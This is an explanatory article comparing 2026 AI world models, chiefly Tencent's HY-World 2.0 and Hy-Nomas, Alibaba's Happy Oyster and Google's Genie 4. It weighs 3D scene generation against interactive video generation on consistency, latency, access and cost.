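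Other developers have mostly built tools for WorldMirror 2.0. An extension for ComfyUI lets users run both versions of WorldMirror and save the resulting Gaussians. The extension had about 40 GitHub stars and was last updated on 30 April, according to RunComfy's *ComfyUI_HYWorld2*. The developer cocktailpeanut made a launcher that uses the app Pinokio to install WorldMirror 2.0 on computers with Nvidia cards.

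The hardware requirements could explain this focus on reconstruction, since WorldMirror 2.0 is the only one of the three main models that fits easily on a home computer. But it was also released almost a month before the others, and the ComfyUI extension was last updated before their weights were available. Research groups have used the generation models too, including Amap's team, which ran the complete system to compare it with its own.

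## Alibaba's Happy Oyster

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, announced its own world model, Happy Oyster, on 16 April 2026, the day Tencent published HY-World 2.0. Happy Oyster generates video that responds to the user's commands while it plays. Its name comes from Shakespeare's line "The world is your oyster", according to *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan).

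Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a new business unit, developed Happy Oyster. Ding (2026) reported in *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with new AI model for 3D video* that, the week before the launch, Alibaba had revealed it was behind Happy Horse, a video generator that topped global rankings on its debut. Both products belong to ATH's AI innovation department, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* (2026).

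### Wandering and Directing

In Wandering mode, the user describes a scene or supplies an image, then moves through it in first or third person. If the image were the photograph of the room with the red chair, the user could turn around and the model would generate the wall behind the camera. Version 1.0, released in June, renamed this mode Adventure and added running, crouching, jumping, attacking, vehicles and weapons.

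In Directing mode, the user stays outside the scene and changes the story as it unfolds. They can use text, voice or images to switch the camera angle, direct a character or alter the plot. With version 1.0, they can also pause, rewind without losing the original, or try several continuations from the same moment. Reference images keep a character's appearance consistent.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster* limits Directing to three minutes of continuous 720p video but doesn't state a limit for Wandering. The one-minute figure for Wandering comes from GMT Eight's *48 Hours Witness AI’s New Battlefield* (2026), which also mentions 480p as a second resolution for Directing. Reports on version 1.0 describe Adventure sessions of more than a minute without naming a maximum.

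Three minutes is long for this kind of model. At the 24 frames per second that GMT Eight reports, it is 4,320 frames, about six times as many as in WorldPlay's 30-second videos.

### How one segment leads to the next

The fullest description of the method comes from 新智元, not from a technical paper. The model compresses the current state of the world into a short summary, called a latent state. It generates a segment of video, updates the summary and uses it for the next segment. Written as a formula (Alibaba has published none), this is

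(new state, next segment) = f(old state, command, references)

Suppose the user knocks over the red chair, leaves the room and comes back. The chair will still be lying on the floor only if the summary recorded that it fell. WorldPlay instead searches for old frames by camera pose, so it could retrieve one from before the fall, with the chair upright. But a short summary can't hold every detail, so the weave of the seat may be different when the user returns.

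The references in the formula should prevent such changes in characters and important props. The model keeps a lasting representation of each one, which its attention layers use throughout the session. A character who leaves the picture for a few minutes should return with the same face and clothes. The description covers only characters and props, so the layout of the room probably depends on the summary alone.

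The system can also save the summary, which lets it return to an earlier moment. According to the developer documentation from fal, a company that hosts AI models, rewinding jumps to the nearest boundary between four-second blocks, and a prepared script for Directing can have up to 45 acts. Forty-five four-second blocks add up to 180 seconds, exactly the three-minute limit, so Directing probably works in four-second units, each with a saved state and room for one new act.

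Key presses and written instructions go through the same interface, so the model doesn't need a fixed list of actions. In 新智元's example, when the user presses "attack", the blow lands, the opponent falls, dust rises and a wine glass drops from a nearby table. The model learned such sequences in training, and no programmer scripted them. It generates the sound together with the picture.

HY-World 2.0's scenes are static, so the game engine handles such reactions. The engine is more predictable, though, because once a developer has set the chair's mass and friction, the same push has the same result each time. Alibaba does not promise this in its description of Happy Oyster.

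### The output is video, not a 3D file

There is no sign that Happy Oyster users can export any geometry, though some of the launch coverage makes it sound like a 3D generator. CnTechPost describes "dynamic three-dimensional environments", and Ding writes that the model can create 3D environments. The scenes look three-dimensional in the way a film does when the camera moves.

The documentation from fal is the best evidence, because it lists what a developer's program sends and receives:

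1. The program sends a text or images, and the system builds a "world" in about 30 to 120 seconds. The program gets back an identification code, a title and the first frame.
2. The user's browser receives live video. In Adventure mode, each command has three parts, for movement, rotation and interaction. Walking forward while looking right is "Front" plus "Mouse_Right". In Directing mode, the user types a sentence such as "A giant robotic dinosaur suddenly appears".
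3. After the session, the system assembles a replay video, with or without a watermark and the user's instructions.

The list contains no mesh, point cloud or Gaussians. IT之家's *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026), a news report on the version for businesses, likewise mentions only video export.

Anyone with a world's code can enter it after the original session ends. But the model generates new video on each visit, so a second visitor who turns away from the opening view may see different surroundings than the first visitor did.

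The program doesn't receive the player's position or a list of objects either. A normal game needs such data to open a door when the player reaches it or to subtract health after a hit. In *How To Create Games With AI*, a guide on fal's website, Heyn builds an action game and two racing games with Happy Oyster. To decide who won a race, a developer would have to read the result from the picture, for example with a second model that analyzes the video.

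Someone who wants 3D data could try feeding a replay to Tencent's WorldMirror 2.0, which accepts video. This might work for an empty room that stays the same throughout, but inconsistent frames or moving characters would spoil the result.

### Access and price up to December 2026

Alibaba opened the product in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Where | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Happy Oyster website | People with early access |
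| 17 June | Chinese website, with version 1.0 | Anyone who registered with a phone number |
| 19 July | Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's platform for AI models | Companies and developers in a limited test |
| By 24 July | fal | Developers with a fal account |

Users of the Chinese website get free credits each day they log in. The business version came with Android, iOS and web software kits for building the live video into other apps. 第一财经's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) calls the July step an official launch in its headline but describes a limited test in the text, as does IT之家.

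Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a price for businesses. fal's *Happy Oyster*, a product listing from July, gives a price of $0 per compute second. The service probably wasn't free, because developers pay in advance for the seconds of access they request, according to fal's documentation.

By 2 November, fal's documentation had the notice "This model is no longer supported" at the top, although the instructions were still there. fal may have stopped offering Happy Oyster, or the notice may be an error. The notice isn't evidence that Alibaba has closed its own service. As of December, version 1.0 still seems to be the latest.

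### Demonstrations but no measurements

Alibaba has kept the model's weights private. It also doesn't seem to have published a technical paper, the parameter count, the hardware the model runs on or any benchmark results. Alibaba Cloud describes the training data only as large collections of long videos. Happy Horse's high rankings are for a different model and don't measure Happy Oyster's performance.

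The public evidence therefore consists mostly of demonstrations. In 新智元's trial of version 1.0, a boxer staggered backwards after a punch, a torch changed the light in a dungeon, an explorer left footprints in deep snow, and a character opened the door of a vintage car, got in and drove away. In 量子位's *我把昨晚的梦输入AI，它居然直接把我拉进去玩儿了一把？* (2026), the reporter recreated a dream about riding a skateboard through a city and steered the rider through turns and jumps.

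These examples suggest that the model can follow commands and generate plausible reactions, but 新智元 presents only successes, so we can't tell how often it fails. WorldPlay's demonstrations also looked good, although it failed at most combined commands before the WorldCompass training.

Outside researchers with access to Happy Oyster could run Tencent's tests of combined commands and out-and-back paths on it. The out-and-back test would show how much of the room the summary retains.

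### How directly it competes with Tencent

Ding describes the launch as a challenge to Tencent. The two companies are certainly after some of the same customers, since both promote their models for film and for trying out game ideas. But the products differ in almost everything else:

| | HY-World 2.0 | Happy Oyster 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3D files | Live video with sound, then a replay |
| Wait before exploring | About 12 minutes on Tencent's hardware | 30 to 120 seconds |
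| Time limit for exploring | None | Three minutes for Directing, unclear for Adventure |
| Moving characters | The developer adds them | The model generates them |
| Model weights | Public, under Tencent's licence | Private |
| Cost | Free download, but the user needs the hardware | Free credits for individuals, no public business price |

A level designer who wants to keep and refine a room needs the files that HY-World 2.0 produces. A director who wants to see two actors argue in that room can get a rough version from Happy Oyster within minutes, while HY-World 2.0 would supply only the empty room. One studio could use both. Tencent's closest equivalents to Happy Oyster are its online models, HY-World 1.5 and Hy-Nomas.

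Some customers would consider only one of the two. A robotics lab that needs a collision mesh can't use Happy Oyster, but 新智元 expects it to be used for virtual companions, livestreams and short dramas whose viewers change the plot, all of which need characters that react immediately.

HY-World 2.0 also does most of its computing before anyone explores the scene, while Happy Oyster needs a server for as long as someone plays. GMT Eight considers it an open question who will pay for that server. If Happy Oyster needs eight processors per live stream, as WorldPlay does, 12 minutes of play would take 96 minutes of processor time, about the same as the estimate for building a whole scene with HY-World 2.0. This comparison is rough because the processors are of different types.

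That kind of demand suits a company that sells computing. Alibaba wants to increase its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold, to $100 billion, within five years, and Ding links the company's recent AI releases to its effort to make money from AI. Tencent has less need to charge for its model because its game studios could benefit from it. GMT Eight argues that Tencent released its model openly to attract developers, while Alibaba kept its model closed to protect the technology.

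Alibaba's target doesn't depend much on Happy Oyster. A fivefold increase in five years requires about 38% annual growth, and Alibaba's cloud revenue was already growing by 36%, according to GMT Eight. At that rate, cloud and AI revenue would reach about $93 billion after five years.

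## 3D scenes or generated video

In its model card, *HY-World 2.0*, Tencent compares the system with video world models such as Google's Genie 3, Nvidia's Cosmos and its own HY-World 1.5. The first three columns of the table below summarize Tencent's comparison, and the last shows what each difference depends on.

| | Video world models | HY-World 2.0 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Video that nobody can edit | Meshes and Gaussians, "fully editable" | The format |
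| Playing time | Limited, typically 1 minute | Unlimited | The format for 3D, the model for video |
| 3D consistency | None; flicker and flaws between views | Built in | The format for repeatability, the model for correctness |
| Real-time drawing | A network pass per frame, long delays | Runs on consumer graphics cards | The format for 3D, the model and hardware for video |
| Control | Imprecise, no real physics | "Zero-error" control, real collisions, accurate lighting | Mostly the game engine |
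| Cost | Grows with every interaction | One generation, then almost nothing | The format, but the total depends on use |
| Game engines | Video files only | Direct import | The format |

### What a stored scene guarantees

Once HY-World 2.0 has saved the room with the red chair, ordinary software calculates every view from the file:

picture = f(scene file, camera pose, lens)

The same inputs always give the same picture, so the chair's back looks the same on every visit. Other programs can also load the file, although Gaussians often need an add-on. Even a better video model can't match this if it only outputs video, so Tencent's claims about output and game engines are right. But "fully editable" is an overstatement because the chair isn't a separate object.

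A 3D scene stays the same for every visitor, including any errors, such as a misplaced wall. A video model might show two different backs of a chair one after the other, which looks like flicker, while a 3D scene may contain a permanent blur of the two.

A scene can also be wrong because it never changes. *Hy-Nomas* gives the example of a wall clock. Someone who leaves a room and returns ten minutes later should find the clock in the same place, showing a time ten minutes later. In a stored scene, the clock stays in place but shows the old time unless a developer animates its hands. A video model that copies the clock from an old frame also shows the old time.

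A user can stay in an HY-World 2.0 scene for any length of time, but the scene ends where WorldNav's paths ended. A video model can keep generating new surroundings for as long as it stays stable.

### Genie 4 and the limits of video in late 2026

Tencent wrote its comparison in the spring, when Genie 3 was Google's newest world model. Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It opened the model to eligible subscribers of its Google AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

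Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). This is longer than Tencent's figure of "typically 1 min", but far from unlimited. Google calls the model early and experimental and warns of visual inconsistencies in longer sessions.

These inconsistencies are visible even in Google's own footage. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples from viewers. In one scene, a castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds. In another, a motorcyclist starts without a helmet and later has one on. The examples don't show how often such errors happen, because viewers picked them. Google also shortened its demonstration sequences, so the footage can't show how consistent a full session stays.

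Several open models have also appeared or improved. Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, released Matrix-Game 3.5 on 19 July, according to 智东西's *Matrix-Game 3.5WAIC首发！开源世界模型一哥，这次要“造世界”不只是“拍视频* (2026). *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) describes the previous version. *Dream machine* (2026) covers Nvidia's SANA-WM. HiDream.ai, another Chinese company, introduced HiDream-O1-World on 17 August, according to 智东西's *国产交互式世界模型上新，文本、图片一键生成3D世界* (2026).

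| Model | Date in 2026 | Length | Speed | Memory of earlier views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | April (paper) | About a minute | Up to 40 frames per second at 720p | Search by camera position |
| SANA-WM | May | 60 seconds | – | – |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | July | About a minute | Up to 20 frames per second at 720p, on one processor | Pieces of old frames, stored with 3D positions |
| HiDream-O1-World | August | – | – | 3D information, plus small adjustments to the model during use |
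| Hy-Nomas | October | 100 seconds in one test | – | Cached results from earlier segments |
| Genie 4 | October | Up to 2 minutes | Real time | – |

(A dash means that these sources give no figure or description.)

The limit on playing time has therefore risen from about one minute to between one and three minutes, counting Happy Oyster's Directing mode. Consistency is harder to compare. On WBench, a benchmark with 289 interactive test cases, HiDream-O1-World scored 88.0 out of 100 for consistency and 73.3 for physics. It came first in the navigation ranking with an average of 80.9, and also had the highest physics score in that ranking. The Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University developed WBench. Fudan also does research with HiDream.ai, so the benchmark isn't entirely independent of that company.

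A model can score well on average and still have poor memory. In July, 智东西 reported that no mainstream world model scored above 0.6 in an industry test of whether objects reappear when the camera returns. It is now too strong to say that video models have no 3D consistency, but Tencent's criticism still holds for long sessions and repeat visits.

### Frames per second and waiting time

Tencent's criticism of real-time drawing combines how many frames a model makes per second with how long the user waits after pressing a key.

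Models that run on a single processor are now fast enough to be usable. Qian and colleagues report speeds of up to 20 frames per second. 智东西 attributes this to using only three denoising steps, doing some calculations with 8-bit numbers, and removing about 75% of the decoder.

Such figures depend heavily on the setup. *WorldRoamBench* adjusts speeds for resolution and gives Matrix-Game 3.0 a score of 4.82 and HY-World 1.5 a score of 0.52. If the unit is millions of pixels per second, these scores correspond to about 5 frames and half a frame per second at 720p. The developers report 40 and 24 frames per second. HY-World 1.5 reaches 24 only with eight data-centre processors and a lot of engineering, and something similar may explain why the developers' figure for Matrix-Game 3.0 is higher than the benchmark's.

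WorldPlay can respond slowly even at a high frame rate because it generates video in chunks of two-thirds of a second. A command that arrives just after a chunk has begun may have to wait that long for the next one. A game engine that draws 60 frames per second can respond within about 17 milliseconds, which gives stored scenes an advantage for fast games, however good the generated room is.

### What a static scene can't show

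Tencent's comparison table doesn't cover movement or events. A room generated by HY-World 2.0 is static, so nobody walks in, rain doesn't run down the window, and the curtain doesn't move. A developer can add all of this, but each addition takes models, animation and code.

A video model can learn such events from ordinary footage. The examples in 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) include a maple seed spinning to the ground, silk moving in the wind and people walking through a crowded railway station. Users can change the weather or add a person by typing a sentence while the scene runs. The model predicts picture and sound together, including dialogue that reacts to what happens.

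Long chains of events are difficult for a model that only predicts the next frames. If a stove catches fire, smoke should follow, then the sprinklers, then people's reactions. Google therefore pairs Genie 4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its general AI models:

1. The user asks for an event, such as a kitchen fire.
2. Gemini breaks the event into smaller steps.
3. Genie 4 generates the scene while Gemini watches the frames and checks whether each step has happened.
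4. If the user intervenes, for example by opening a window, Gemini revises the remaining steps.

Google also has aims beyond entertainment, calling Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most tasks people can. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that convincing fake worlds don't show that AI understands the real one. Still, the aim makes the choice of video easier to understand, because an AI agent can learn little about what happens when it pushes a chair if the chair can't move.

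The main weakness of this argument is that physics can look plausible without being accurate. A model can generate one convincing clip of a bursting watermelon without handling mass and force consistently across hundreds of clips. Popular AI points out that Google published no repeatable physics test and lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy among its open problems. A robot trained in such a world could learn to rely on effects that don't exist in the real world.

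Tencent's claim of "real physics" needs a similar qualification, because the game engine's results are only as good as the mesh and the values a developer enters. "Zero-error control" is accurate for the camera, because code can move it exactly 1 metre. WorldPlay carried out only about 55% of combined commands correctly, even after extra training. "Accurate lighting" is the weakest claim in the row, since the exported room's lighting is fixed.

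The engine also stores facts that aren't visible in the picture. If a player locks a door and walks away, the engine keeps the door's state as "locked" until something changes it. A video model has to retain that fact in its memory or infer it from the door's appearance.

Video also has an advantage in training data. In 2025, Tencent's *HunyuanWorld 1.0* credited video-based methods with rich diversity and described 3D-based methods as short of training data and inefficient with memory. The comparison on the 2026 model card omits both drawbacks of 3D.

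### Hy-Nomas, Tencent's newest video model

In October 2026, six months after HY-World 2.0, Tencent's Hy Visual Generation Team published *Hy-Nomas* along with its weights, code and benchmarks. The model has 8 billion parameters and generates about a minute of 720p video while the user types instructions, steers the camera or alternates between the two.

The length depends on how much the encoder compresses the video. A frame of 1,280 by 704 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 22 cells, or 880 tokens. One set of tokens covers four frames, so a second of video at 24 frames per second needs 6 · 880 = 5,280 tokens. The team trained the model on sequences of up to 360,000 tokens, or about 68 seconds. HunyuanVideo 1.5, the video model that Hy-Nomas started from, compresses height and width half as much. It would need four times as many tokens for the same video, so the same limit would cover about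 17 seconds.

An interactive model also has to forget commands without forgetting their results. Suppose the user types "a man knocks over the red chair". If the model keeps reading this sentence, the man may knock the chair over again and again. Hy-Nomas handles descriptions and actions differently:

- A description, such as "a room with a white wall and a red chair", stays available to all later segments.
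- An action has a start and an end time. Video tokens can use its text only if they belong to the same segment and fall between those times.

The fallen chair then persists because the model can still use the cached frames that show it. A separate vision-language model turns the user's request into this structured form and sets the length of the next segment.

Like Lyra 2.0, Hy-Nomas trains on its own flawed output. But it leaves a random share of the noise, between 10 and 30%, in each predicted segment it uses as history for the next one. This is close to the noise level of the history in actual use.

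A final round of training reduces the number of network passes per segment from 100 to four. Using several methods for saving memory, the team generated a 100-second video in seven segments with peak memory use of 20.53 gibibytes, which fits on an RTX 4090. This adds delay because the program keeps moving parts of the model between the card and the computer's main memory. The shortcuts can also introduce small differences that become more noticeable over several segments.

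The team compared Hy-Nomas with three other models by showing pairs of videos to trained human judges:

| Test | Opponent | Hy-Nomas wins | Ties | Hy-Nomas loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Genie 3 | 13.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Spatial memory | Happy Oyster | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Spatial memory | LingBot-World v2 | 58.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |

In the memory test, the camera turns away from an object, such as a red toolbox, and returns to it four times. Genie 3 won in 18 of the 60 scenes, tied in 34 and lost in 8. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 13, so Genie 3 is probably better at this, though not certainly. The team didn't test Genie 4.

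Hy-Nomas did better at following text, winning 65.0% of comparisons with Happy Oyster and 75.0% with LingBot-World v2, an open model that it also beat on physical plausibility. Tencent designed the tests, and models that needed a starting image got one generated by Hy-Nomas, which may have favored Hy-Nomas. None of the tests includes a stored 3D scene. HY-World 2.0 would pass the toolbox test almost by definition but couldn't attempt the text test.

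Tencent therefore hasn't settled on one approach. The Hy-Nomas team says it chose video because of the amount and variety available for training. It doesn't argue that stored scenes are obsolete, and it lists memory as the main area for improvement. Different teams built the two systems, so Hy-Nomas isn't evidence that Tencent changed direction after April. It does show that Tencent researchers think the problems with video listed in the company's comparison are worth trying to solve.

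### What a minute of play costs

Because HY-World 2.0 computes in advance and a video model computes during play, the cheaper choice depends on how long people play in total. If building the scene takes 712 seconds on g processors and the video model needs v processors per player, the costs are equal after

T = (712 / 60) · (g / v) minutes

T is 95 minutes if g is eight processors, as estimated earlier, and v is one, Matrix-Game 3.5's figure. The table assumes that every processor costs the same per minute and that each video processor serves one player at a time.

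| Use | Total playing time | 3D scene | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director tries out one idea | 5 minutes | 95 processor-minutes | 5 processor-minutes |
| A designer tests a level | 3 hours | 95 | 180 |
| 1,000 players spend half an hour each | 500 hours | 95 | 30,000 |

The video model is 19 times cheaper for the director and avoids a 12-minute wait, but the 3D scene is more than 300 times cheaper for the game with 1,000 players.

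The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If the video model needs eight processors, as WorldPlay does, it uses as much processor time as HY-World 2.0 after 12 minutes. The break-even point is also 12 minutes if HY-World 2.0 and the video model each need just one processor. If the designer discards three generated scenes for each one that works, a usable scene takes 380 processor-minutes, and the break-even point with a one-processor video model rises to more than six hours.

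Tencent's "≈ 0" is a fair approximation of the cost of drawing the finished scene. If a player's graphics card uses 300 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing the scene costs a tenth of a cent per minute. A processor running a video model costs about 3.3 cents per minute at a rental price of $2 per hour. These figures leave out the work of animators and programmers, which can easily cost more than either. HY-World 2.0 saves money for a studio that only needs an empty room, but a studio that needs a crowded railway station has to pay animators and programmers to add the crowd.

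### Systems that combine the two

HY-World 2.0 combines the two approaches by generating views with a video diffusion model and then turning them into fixed 3D geometry. The report *HY-World 2.0* credits video diffusion models with making scenes larger and pictures better than in version 1.0. The scenes keep some of the variety that the video model learned, but the conversion to fixed geometry removes all movement.

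Matrix-Game 3.5 also combines 3D geometry with video generation, but it uses the geometry as a memory and generates the final picture as video. Qian and colleagues argue that points and splats constrain the geometry well but leave little flexibility for new content. Their model therefore stores small pieces of earlier frames, called patches, each with a position in 3D. When the user returns to the red chair, the program projects the patches into the new view, much as WorldStereo 2.0 does with its point cloud. If a patch of the chair and a patch of the wall land in the same place, the program keeps the nearer one. The video model then generates the picture using the patches as references, and invents content where no patch exists.

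The program filters moving objects out of the patches, because storing a man at five points on his walk across the room would put five men in the memory. It separately keeps reference images of the main character from several angles, so the character can move and change while the room stays in place.

The references guide the model but don't force it to copy them. This lets the lighting change when a storm begins, but the chair might come back slightly different. Like Voyager's cache, the method depends on accurate depth.

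HiDream-O1-World takes a similar approach. It stores information about shapes and positions in its memory and adjusts the model slightly while the user plays, so that new frames match the geometry of the current scene. 智东西 notes that the model's speed, cost and stability over long sessions still need testing.

The Hy-Nomas team suggests dividing the memory further. Geometry would record where things are, reference images would show how they look, and text would describe what has happened to them. For the wall clock, an AI agent would store the clock's position, a picture of it and the time it showed. When the user came back after ten minutes, the agent would calculate the new time and pass it to the video model with the picture. The proposal hasn't been tested. It would need a reliable record of the scene and a model that can show the scene changing. HY-World 2.0's files could partly provide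 the record, but HY-World 2.0 doesn't have such a model.
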